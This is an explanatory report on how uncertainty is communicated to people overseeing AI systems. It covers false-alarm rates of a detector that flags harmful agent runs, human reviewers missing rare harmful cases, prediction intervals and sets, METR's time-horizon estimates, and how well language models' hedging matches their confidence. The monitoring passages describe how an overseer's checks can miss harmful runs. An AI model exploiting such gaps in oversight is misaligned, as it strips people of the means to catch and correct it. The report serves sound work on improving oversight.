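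Von Felten and colleagues recommend balanced training data, but this isn't a general cure. A model trained on equal numbers of colds and dengue cases would still greatly overestimate the probability of dengue in Europe. Similarly, if developers test the company's detector on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless runs, it flags 900 of the harmful runs and 10 of the harmless ones, so 99% of its alarms are correct. In the company's own data, where one run in a thousand is harmful, only 8% of its alarms are correct. If the confidence score were calibrated on the balanced test, the overseer would still see "99%" with each alarm. The software would be making the same error as a person who adds 90 out of 100 to 1 out of 100.

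### Missing rare events without any arithmetic

After an alarm, someone may have to review the run and decide whether it was harmful. This takes no arithmetic, but rarity still affects the result. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, study people who label images for training AI models. They reanalysed an experiment in which students were told how common cancerous cells would be, then sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students missed a larger share of the cancerous cells when those cells were rarer. When one picture in ten showed a cancerous cell, they missed 51% of them.

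People took the base rate into account here. If one cell in ten is cancerous and a picture fits both kinds equally well, the cell is 90% likely to be healthy, so a labeler who wants to be right as often as possible should call it healthy. But a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm, so the labeler should set the threshold for calling a cell cancerous well below 50%.

Companies often give each item to several labelers and take the majority answer. This made the misses slightly worse, because a majority vote helps only when each person is right more than half the time. If each labeler recognises a certain cancerous cell with a probability of 40%, the chance that at least two out of three do so is

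0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 35%.

The overseer reading flagged logs is in a similar position to these students, since 9 of the 109 runs are harmful, which is close to one in ten. If she missed half of those 9, she and the detector together would catch only four or five of the ten harmful runs, and adding more reviewers might not help. Reading a log differs from looking at a cell, so her actual miss rate could be much higher or lower.

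Epping and colleagues tested remedies in a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete to label medical images. One picture in five showed a cancerous cell. Some participants answered yes or no, while others gave a probability. In the groups whose practice pictures had the same share of cancerous cells, the majority of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of cancerous cells. Averaging nine probabilities missed fewer, because an answer of "40%" conveys some suspicion of cancer that a plain "no" leaves out.

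The researchers then used pictures with known answers to correct the probabilities by rescaling the odds. Tripling the odds, for example, changes an average answer of 30% to 56%, which turns a miss into a correct detection. Correcting each person's answers separately raised individual misses to about 60%. Correcting the group's averages as well reduced the group's misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. If an organisation knows the true status of enough runs, it could do the same with flagged runs by asking reviewers for a probability and choosing the threshold afterwards.

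### When nobody knows the base rate

The 8% answer depends on one run in a thousand being harmful. In the next table, the detector stays the same and only the share of harmful runs changes.

| Harmful runs per 100,000 | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Chance that a flagged run is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
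| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |

The overseer with a 20% threshold for stopping a run should let flagged runs continue in the first two rows and stop them in the last two. If she doesn't know which row applies, writing the problem as counts can't help her choose. It may mislead her, because "9 of the 109 flagged runs" sounds like a record of what happened, when the numbers could equally come from multiplying a laboratory result by somebody's guess. Weber and colleagues call these two kinds of natural frequency "empirically sampled" and "expected", and an alarm should make clear which kind it shows.

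The company can estimate how reliable its alarms are, without knowing the base rate or using Bayes' rule, by checking a batch of flagged runs and counting how many were harmful. If 9 of 109 were harmful, the estimate is about 8%. This is rough, since a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15% could easily produce that count. The company also needs a new estimate when it changes its agents or gives them new tasks, because harmful runs may then become more or less common.

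To find out how many harmful runs the detector misses, someone has to check runs that didn't set off the alarm. The original example has 9,891 of these, and one is harmful. A reviewer who read 300 of them at random would have a 97% chance of not finding the harmful one.

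## How do people read ranges, intervals and sets of possible answers?

A single probability can describe how far to trust an alarm, which is either right or wrong. A forecast of an amount can miss by a little or a lot, so forecasters often give an interval, a lower and an upper figure that the true value should fall between. An interval's coverage is how often intervals made the same way contain the true value.

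Suppose the company's model uses contract dates to forecast that next month's bills will total $100,000. Its past errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10,000. The model can report this forecast in two ways.

| Coverage | Interval | Chance that the bills exceed the upper figure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $93,000 to $107,000 | 25% |
| 90% | $84,000 to $116,000 | 5% |

The second interval is more likely to contain the true total only because it is wider; both intervals are based on the same information. An employee who keeps $116,000 in the account will run short about one month in 20, and one who keeps $107,000 will run short one month in four. If the screen shows "$93,000 to $107,000" without the coverage, she may assume that the total is almost sure to fall inside that range and keep only $107,000.

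High coverage alone doesn't make an interval useful. "Between $0 and $1 million" would be right nearly every month but too wide to help her. She needs the narrowest interval that contains the true total as often as promised.

### Why wide intervals sound less certain

*Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain* (Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people see this trade-off. In five experiments, 923 people read forecasts from imaginary teams of climate scientists. One team might predict that temperatures would rise by 1.1 to 6.4°C by the end of the century, and another by 2.2 to 5.4°C. The second range lies inside the first, so the first team must be right whenever the second is.

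Most participants said that the wide interval conveyed more uncertainty, which is reasonable because it leaves more temperatures open. But when asked which forecast was more likely or more certain *to be correct*, only about 40% chose the wide one, and 25% chose the narrow one. Across both kinds of question, in the four experiments that offered a third option, 45% treated the narrow interval as more certain and 26% the wide one.

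People expect experts to be precise, and in one of the experiments participants rated narrow intervals as easier to take in and a sign of greater expertise. That inference is reasonable when two teams both give calibrated 90% intervals, because the team with the narrower interval knows more. But these participants saw no coverage figures, so they couldn't tell whether the team with the wide interval knew less or was only being more careful.

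Explanation did little to change this view. Telling people that the ranges reflected differences between countries had no detectable effect on their choices. In a sixth experiment, Løhre and colleagues explained both ways of thinking to 105 students in Oslo, using forecasts that the fjord would rise by 20–60 cm or 30–50 cm. The students still found it more intuitive that wide intervals mean uncertainty, but only by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. This preference was no weaker among more numerate students.

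Stating an interval's probability seems to work better. Løhre and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Teigen and others in which most people said that a wide interval with a 90% probability was more certain than a narrow one with 50%. Løhre and colleagues also suggest giving both intervals, though they didn't test this format. The company would then report "an even chance of $93,000 to $107,000, and a 90% chance of $84,000 to $116,000". The employee could see that both intervals come from the same forecast, but she would have four dollar figures to read instead of two.

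### Do ranges reduce trust?

If wide intervals sound uncertain, an organisation may worry that publishing any interval will reduce trust in it. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as migration and global warming. Some saw the figure with a numerical range, and others saw it with a verbal statement that it was uncertain and might be higher or lower.

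People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. One likely reason is that readers can see from a range how wrong the figure might be, but have to guess when the warning is vague. These experiments did not measure people's decisions.

A range can increase trust. Stanford News (2019) describes an experiment in which Lauren Howe and colleagues showed 1,174 American adults a prediction of sea-level rise. Adding both a best and a worst case to the most likely amount increased trust in the scientists, but adding only the worst case did not. *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, a summary of the same study, reports that the benefit disappeared when the scientists added that unpredictable storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify. An AI developer that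 publishes an interval and then admits that it leaves out the largest source of error may therefore gain no trust from the interval, even though the admission is the more useful part of the report.

### Temperature ranges and decisions

Research on weather forecasts gives better evidence of how people use intervals. Savelli and Joslyn (2013), in *The advantages of predictive interval forecasts for non-expert users and the impact of visualizations*, gave members of the public temperature forecasts with 80% intervals. Compared with people who saw a single temperature, those who saw intervals were better at spotting unreliable forecasts, expected a narrower range of outcomes and were more decisive. People who see a single temperature know it could be wrong, but they have to guess by how much.

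The experiments also revealed a misreading that the designers had not expected. When a graphic showed the interval for one temperature, about a third of viewers took its upper end to be the daytime high and its lower end to be the night-time low, even though a key explained the symbols. Joslyn and Savelli later called this the deterministic construal error, in which readers think a display of uncertainty shows something definite. They point out that most studies can't detect it because researchers tell participants at the start that the display shows uncertainty, but software users are seldom told this.

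Even a reader who understands an interval may have trouble acting on it. Suppose that salting a town's roads costs $1,000 and an untreated freeze costs $6,000, so salting is worthwhile if the chance of a freeze is above 1/6, or about 17%. An 80% interval normally leaves a 10% chance on each side. If the interval for the overnight low is 0 to 4°C, the chance of a freeze is therefore 10%, and the town should not salt. If the interval is −1 to 3°C, the chance is higher than 10%, but the interval alone doesn't show whether it exceeds 17%. If the forecast follows a bell curve, the chance is about 26%, and the town should salt.

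A forecaster who knows which temperature matters can do this calculation for the reader. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012), people deciding whether to salt roads did better when they saw the probability of freezing and the expected temperature than when they saw the temperature alone. An interval makes more sense when readers have different thresholds, or when the forecaster doesn't know them.

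### An interval for what AI can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes one of the best-known intervals in AI, the confidence interval for a model's 50% time horizon. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it, then fits a curve for each model showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) estimated it at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

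The two percentages are easy to confuse. The 50% is the model's predicted success rate on tasks of that length, and the 95% is the intended coverage of the interval. The interval describes how uncertain METR is about a single figure, but someone who reads it as the weather viewers read theirs might conclude that the model can handle tasks of between two and 20 hours.

The upper end of that interval is 11 times the lower, so even if horizons double every four months, roughly their recent pace, the interval spans about 14 months of progress. METR doubted the upper end. Its collection had too few long tasks to rule out a 20-hour horizon, but its staff would have been surprised by one that long.

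Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to METR (2026), the test contained about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval comes from extending the curve well past the longest task. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

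An interval covers only the errors included in its calculation. METR's intervals showed how much its time horizon estimates would vary with a different sample of tasks, but METR treated the human completion times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in those times, which widened the intervals by 14%. If the times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any one model's horizon.

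METR updated its time horizon plot in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, such as designing a new AI evaluation, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although the newest models came closer than those of a year before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the figures for how long the new tasks take people are estimates, and there are too few tasks requiring judgement to predict how fast models will improve at such tasks.

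The larger omission is that an interval calculated by resampling benchmark tasks doesn't account for how those tasks differ from everyday work. Most of METR's earlier tasks were self-contained, with success criteria that a computer could check. Faisal describes an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam, who used data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate the length of real tasks that their models complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about nine minutes and 16 minutes, while those extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher.

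An overseer also learns little from a horizon about how a model will do on a particular task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate of about 50% was therefore a wrong estimate for most of the individual tasks.

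### How a prediction set works

The same gap between averages and cases affects prediction sets. A payment date can't usefully have an interval, because the contract may name 1 March and 3 May and nothing in between. The system can list the candidates instead, and conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, decides how long the list should be. To get lists that contain the correct date 90% of the time, the company could proceed as follows:

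1. Take 99 contracts whose correct dates are known, and which the model did not train on.
2. Record the probability the model gave to the correct date in each one.
3. Sort these 99 probabilities and find the tenth lowest. Suppose it is 15%.
4. For each new contract, list every date to which the model gives at least 15%.

If the model gives 55% to 1 March, 30% to 3 May and 5% to each of three other dates, the list contains the first two. If it gives 97% to one date, the list contains only that one. A longer list therefore means the model is less certain.

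The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranking. Add the new contract to the 99 old ones and sort all 100 by the probability the model gave to the correct date. If the new contract is the same kind as the others, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. The list misses the correct date only if the contract lands in one of the bottom ten, which has a 10% chance. In general, for an error rate α chosen in advance,

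P(the correct answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated, but a poor model needs longer lists to meet it.

The 90% is an average over all contracts, so coverage can be much lower for some types of contract. Suppose that out of 1,000 contracts, 900 are standard and 100 have handwritten amendments. If the list contains the correct date for 882 of the standard contracts and 18 of the amended ones, coverage is exactly 90%. An employee with an amended contract sees a reported coverage of 90%, but her list contains the correct date only 18% of the time. Because the 90% is an average, she also can't infer that a list with a single date is 90% likely to be right.

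Second, the guarantee averages over the possible choices of 99 test contracts. With any one batch, the company's coverage could easily fall anywhere between about 83% and 95%. A larger batch narrows this range, but it doesn't help if the company starts processing leases, because leases are a different kind of document from the test contracts and the ranking argument fails.

### Do sets help people choose?

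Two experiments from 2024 seem to conflict on how much conformal sets help people. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which people classified images and text. Those who saw conformal sets were more accurate than those who saw fixed-size sets with the same coverage. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Dongping Zhang, Angelos Chatzimparmpas and colleagues compared conformal sets with the model's single best answer and with a fixed-length list. On easy images, the conformal sets did no better than the other displays and sometimes worse. They offered some advantage on images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were small.

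The results are compatible because the two teams asked different questions. Cresswell and colleagues held coverage constant and found that it helps to let the length of the list vary with the model's doubt. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a list beats one answer. For an easy image, one good answer is hard to improve on, because extra candidates give the person more to rule out and more chances to pick a wrong one. The lists helped on unusual images, but a guarantee based on ordinary images may fail for those.

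People may also do better when they can choose only from the list of possible answers. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2024), Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez studied 2,751 people and found that those restricted to the list outperformed those who could also choose something else. This restriction suits a company that wants the most correct labels, but it is a bad rule for oversight because people can't give the correct answer when it is missing from the list.

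Running the procedure separately for each group would even out coverage, so that amended contracts get 90% too. Cresswell and colleagues tested a version of this in a 2025 follow-up, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, and found that equal coverage made the benefit people got from the sets *less* equal across groups. To reach the same coverage on harder cases, the system has to produce longer lists, which narrow down the choice less, so a coverage guarantee is a poor guide to how much a list helps its reader. Making the lists similar in length reduced the disparity.

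### Showing the top two answers

The simplest set always has two answers. Xu and colleagues tested this on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. Unlike a conformal set, this display has no coverage guarantee, and its length does not change with the model's uncertainty.

On the 122 test questions, people working alone were right 28.4% of the time, and people who saw the model's two answers were right 38.3% of the time. The model alone scored 37.7%, so people with its help did about as well as if they had always accepted its first choice.

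| | Gain in human accuracy from seeing two answers |
|---|---|
| Questions the model got right | 17.4 points |
| Questions the model got wrong | 5.3 points (not significant) |

About two-thirds of the gain came from the questions the model got right, although these made up just over a third of the total. The smaller gain on the questions it got wrong could be due to chance, but the test was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The participants were members of the public, and experts might have found more of the model's errors.

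Participants tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Suggestions were useful when they saved effort, for example by turning a search through a long text into a check of one specific claim. On tedious questions, people sometimes adopted a wrong suggestion to avoid the work. If the employee sees "1 March or 3 May" and behaves the same way, she will file 1 March without opening the contract, and the list will have helped her little more than a single date would.

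## Do language models mean what people mean by "likely"?

A language model that reports uncertainty in words needs two separate abilities. It has to use phrases such as "likely" for roughly the same probabilities as its readers do, and it has to choose the phrase that matches its own chance of being right. A model can have the first ability without the second. For example, it could correctly answer that people take "unlikely" to mean about 20%, yet write "an error is unlikely" below a contract table that has a 60% chance of containing one.

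### What number does a model give for "likely"?

Researchers test the first ability by asking models what probability a phrase expresses, as psychologists do with people. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people and ten models sentences in which, for example, Maria believes it is "likely" that her boss has two pets, and asked how probable Maria thinks it is. Across 14 expressions, seven of the models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, matched a randomly chosen person's answer more often than another person did.

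The models did worse when they had prior knowledge of whether the statement was true. If Maria believes something is "likely", the number assigned to her belief should be the same whether or not she is right. But the six best models gave numbers that were 7 points lower on average for false statements than for true ones, a much larger gap than people showed. For "possible", the gap was almost 50 points. ChatGPT's writing showed the same bias. When a passage said scientists thought it "probable" that humans are the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote a headline saying that they "conclude" this. When the "probable" claim was that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, the headline mentioned only a "possible link". Toning down a false claim about vaccines may be welcome, but a model that summarises another system's warnings could change their probabilities in the same way.

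*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) reported a less favourable result. It compared models with a survey of 123 people on 17 expressions and found significant differences on 11 for GPT-3.5 and 12 for GPT-4. GPT-4's median answer matched people's for "almost certain" and "highly likely" but was 15 points away for "likely" and 10 points away for "unlikely". The two studies are compatible because people disagree so much about these phrases that a model can be closer to the average than most individuals are and still differ measurably from it.

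Those models are now old. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (August 2026), Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic tested 19 models, from small ones such as Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model ten times what probability each of 11 expressions meant, and compared the answers with averages that the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people. The models' averages ranked the expressions in the same order as people's and were mostly close to them. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged 51% for the models and 37% for people. People disagree about that word, and tend to put it near zero or near 50%.

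The models generally gave the expressions higher probabilities than people did, except for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Petridis and colleagues warn that this could falsely reassure readers. If a model describes an error as "unlikely" and uses the word for a higher probability than the reader has in mind, the reader will underestimate the chance of that error.

Whether a reader understands these phrases as a model means them depends on which group of people the reader resembles. In Mosteller and Youtz's averages, the probabilities for "very likely" and "very unlikely" add up to 93%. The Illinois volunteers who read climate sentences without definitions gave 81% and 35%, which add up to 116%. The models' probabilities add up to 96%, closer to the total for people rating isolated words than to the total for people reading a report. A model that agrees with the standard human benchmark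 may still use "very unlikely" for a smaller chance than its readers infer.

### From a number to a word and back

The researchers also gave the same 19 models a round-trip test, which checks whether a model uses its own vocabulary consistently. They picked a random number from 0 to 100 and asked the model for a word or short phrase to describe that probability. In a separate query, they gave the phrase back and asked what number it meant. If a model turns 80% into "very likely" and "very likely" into 90%, its round-trip error is 10 points. They ran 150 round trips for each model.

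Some error is unavoidable because phrases are coarser than numbers. A model with five evenly spaced phrases uses each one for a 20-point range, so it will be off by 5 points on average even if it is perfectly consistent. A model that always returns 50% regardless of the question will be off by 25 points on average, so an average error above 25 is worse than no information.

| Model | Average round-trip error (points) |
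|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

The last four models did worse than a constant answer of 50%, and Mistral 7B's answers were statistically indistinguishable from chance. GPT-5.4 nano failed mainly when converting words back to numbers. When the researchers asked it to explain its figure for "impossible", it sometimes answered 50% because it had no context, and at least once it reversed the scale and answered 90%. Another small model, GPT-OSS-20B, did well at converting numbers to words and back, but once put "almost certain" at about 1% because it was estimating how often the prompt's wording would occur in ordinary text.

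Smaller models generally did worse than larger ones from the same family. This matters for jobs like copying dates from contracts, where a company might well choose a small, cheap model, and for cases where one AI system reads a warning written by another.

The test can't detect a model that consistently misuses a word. A model that always used "unlikely" for 80% would convert the number to the word and back without error, but it would mislead readers. The researchers also gave the model the probability, whereas a model reporting on its own work has to estimate it.

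### Describing a forecast in words

Many systems use one model to make a prediction and a language model to explain it. In July 2026, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil simulated this arrangement in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. They gave nine language models lists of 100 probabilities, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, presented as the output of a system predicting events such as floods, cancer or the northern lights. For each list, the language model had to choose one of seven likelihood phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven phrases for how uncertain the prediction was, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". It was given no numerical definitions of the phrases.

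The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same list again, which is the sense of "consistent" in the title. The calibration score measured whether a model used stronger phrases for higher numbers, with points taken off if it never used some of the phrases. This differs from calibration as defined earlier. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood, Qwen3-32B 0.78 and Qwen3-4B 0.70. The other six, GPT-4.1 mini and five small open models, generally did worse.

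GPT-5.4 also came close to the official meanings. Its phrases missed the middle of reference ranges, which were based partly on the IPCC's, by an average of 8 points, while most other models missed by 24 to 41 points. It was the only large frontier model in the study, so the result doesn't show whether its competitors come as close.

For the uncertainty phrases, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. All of them kept to moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". Giving the models the exact statistics, so they didn't have to work them out from the list, made no difference. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble choosing the words rather than reading the numbers. Tang and colleagues had found a similar weakness in GPT-4, which did better than chance at turning sample data into phrases but was far from using them consistently.

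The low uncertainty scores may exaggerate the problem. Even the most uncertain forecasts in the test had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a sensible forecaster might never call one "completely uncertain", yet models lost points for leaving that phrase out. When the researchers scored the answers against the actual spread of the probabilities, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

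### Do models hedge when they are unsure?

A model that describes its own answer has no list of probabilities to read. Researchers call its wording faithful if it sounds as confident as the model's behaviour shows it to be. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured this in three steps:

1. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rates how decisive each claim in the answer sounds, from 0 to 1.
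2. The model answers the same question 20 more times, and its confidence in the claim is the share of those answers that agree with it.
3. The faithfulness of the answer is 1 minus the average gap between the two figures.

For example, when asked who produced the film *Yuva*, GPT-4o mini replied "A.R. Rahman" without any hedge, so its decisiveness was 1. Its confidence was only 0.4, because many of its other answers named someone else. The gap is 0.6, and the faithfulness is 0.4. (Rahman was not the producer.)

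The overall score gives equal weight to every level of confidence, so a model can't do well just by sounding certain on a test full of easy questions. According to *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), a score of 1 means the model's wording matches its confidence exactly, 0.5 means the two are unrelated, and 0 means the model sounds most certain when it is least confident. Liu and colleagues tested 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on ten sets of questions. Without special instructions, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, mainly because they rarely hedged.

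MetaFaith is a set of instructions meant to fix this without retraining the model. The most successful version tells the model that it has a precise sense of its own uncertainty and gives it a list of phrases with percentages from a survey of people: "almost certain" is 92%, "likely" 71%, "about even" 51% and "unlikely" 21%. The table compares MetaFaith with a simple request to hedge when uncertain.

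| Model | No instruction | Simple request | MetaFaith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

The paper's headline improvement of "up to 61%" matches Tulu 3 70B's rise from 0.39 to 0.63. That model started from the lowest score, and the same calculation gives 25% for GPT-4o mini and 15% for Qwen2.5-72B. The models' accuracy changed little.

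In a test of four models on one set of questions, the phrase list alone produced roughly half to three-quarters of the full gain. Models seem to benefit from a defined vocabulary more reliably than human readers do, perhaps because the definitions are available to them every time they write.

But these scores can't show that the models learned which answers to hedge. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, while one that called every answer "about even" would score 0.75, because confidence levels spread evenly between 0 and 1 are on average 0.25 from the middle. That is higher than any score in the table, but the model's hedges wouldn't help an overseer decide which answers to check. Some of MetaFaith's gain could therefore come from hedging more often, whether or not the hedges are in the right places. There is some evidence against this explanation. Three graduate students compared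 sets of answers to the same question, which let them see whether the model contradicted itself, and they preferred MetaFaith's sets to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

The ratings of decisiveness are also rough, correlating with human ratings at about 0.67. Google is retiring the model that produced them, so *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash instead. Scores from the two models may not be comparable.

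### Learning what a model means by its phrases

If a model uses phrases in its own way, a developer could keep its wording and work out what probability each phrase stands for in that model's answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the probabilities that people assign to 115 phrases and applied them to hedges written by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but worse than chance on GPT-4o's answers to school maths problems. The researchers then replaced them with probabilities fitted to how often each model was right when it used each phrase. The fitted probabilities worked about as well as methods that ask the model the same question many times, and needed only one answer.

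For this to work on new tasks, a phrase has to keep its meaning from one task to the next. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 sets of questions. They calculated each model's average confidence when it used a given phrase, again measuring confidence by whether repeated answers agreed. They then used that average to predict the model's confidence in other answers containing the phrase.

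For GPT-5, whose average round-trip error was 4.6 points, the predictions were off by an average of 11 points within the same set of questions and 26 points on a different set. GPT-5 uses phrases consistently when someone gives it a number, but the same phrase reflects different levels of confidence when it describes its own answers. The predictions for Gemini 3.1 Pro were better, with errors of 8 and 12 points, but its confidence hardly differed from one phrase to another, so its choice of phrase conveyed little about how confident it was.

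Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across tasks, but much of that agreement came from counting the absence of a hedge as a phrase. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reader may learn something from whether such a model hedged, but much less from whether it wrote "probably" or "possibly".

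### Why can't better wording fix a weak signal?

A model could use every phrase exactly as people do, and always choose the one that matches its confidence, yet still leave the overseer unable to tell good answers from bad ones. If it reads a contract 20 times and gives 3 May every time, "almost certain" faithfully describes its confidence. But if the date in the contract is 1 March, an employee who trusts that phrase files the wrong date. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can remove them.

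Putting a model's confidence into words can't add information, and it can lose some if the same word covers both 70% and 80%. The phrases therefore can't separate right answers from wrong ones better than the underlying confidence scores do. Researchers often measure this separation, called discrimination, with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

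Yona and colleagues simulated a model that answers 25% of questions wrongly and has well-calibrated confidence with an AUROC of 0.71. Suppose its developer wants to cut errors from 25% to 5% by withholding the answers in which the model is least confident. Because right and wrong answers often have similar confidence, the developer would also have to withhold 52% of the correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 750 are correct, and users would lose 390 of them.

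| AUROC | Correct answers lost in cutting errors from 25% to 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | About 28% |
| 0.95 or more | Less than 5% |

The published results they review mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions. For example, GPT-4 scored at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.68–0.72 when writing biographies.

They propose that models give the uncertain answers with a hedge instead of withholding them. Users then keep the 390 correct answers, and a wrong answer marked as doubtful does less harm than one stated as fact. This works well for someone who wants ideas to follow up. It helps an overseer less, because she still has to use the same weak signal to decide which hedged answers to check. If she checks every answer the developer would have withheld, at 5 minutes each, she spends 32.5 hours confirming the 390 that were already correct.

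Better models could reduce this drawback. Yona and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, express their confidence better than other models, even though they sometimes make more factual errors. But the AUROC figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini are weak evidence about current systems. The newest model in any of these experiments, GPT-5.5, was tested only on vocabulary, and no known study has repeated the faithfulness tests on the leading models released since.

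## How do users respond to a language model's stated uncertainty?

Most people who use a language model never see its confidence scores, so they judge from an answer's wording how likely it is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared these judgments with the model's own confidence. The model's confidence tracked its accuracy better than readers' confidence in its answers did, a difference the researchers call the calibration gap.

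### Measuring the calibration gap

The researchers recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States, most of whom lacked expert knowledge of the questions. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and world history, while GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was the probability it gave to the letter of its chosen answer. For trivia, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

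To score both kinds of confidence, the researchers grouped answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. If readers averaged 90% confidence in a group of answers and only 60% were right, the error for that group was 30 points. The table shows the average error across groups, along with AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

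| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average calibration error (points)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Readers, default explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| **AUROC** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
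| Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With default explanations, the calibration gap for GPT-3.5 was 16 points, mainly because readers trusted the model too much. The gap for GPT-4o mini was only 2 points, but its readers were just as bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 (guessing would give 0.5).

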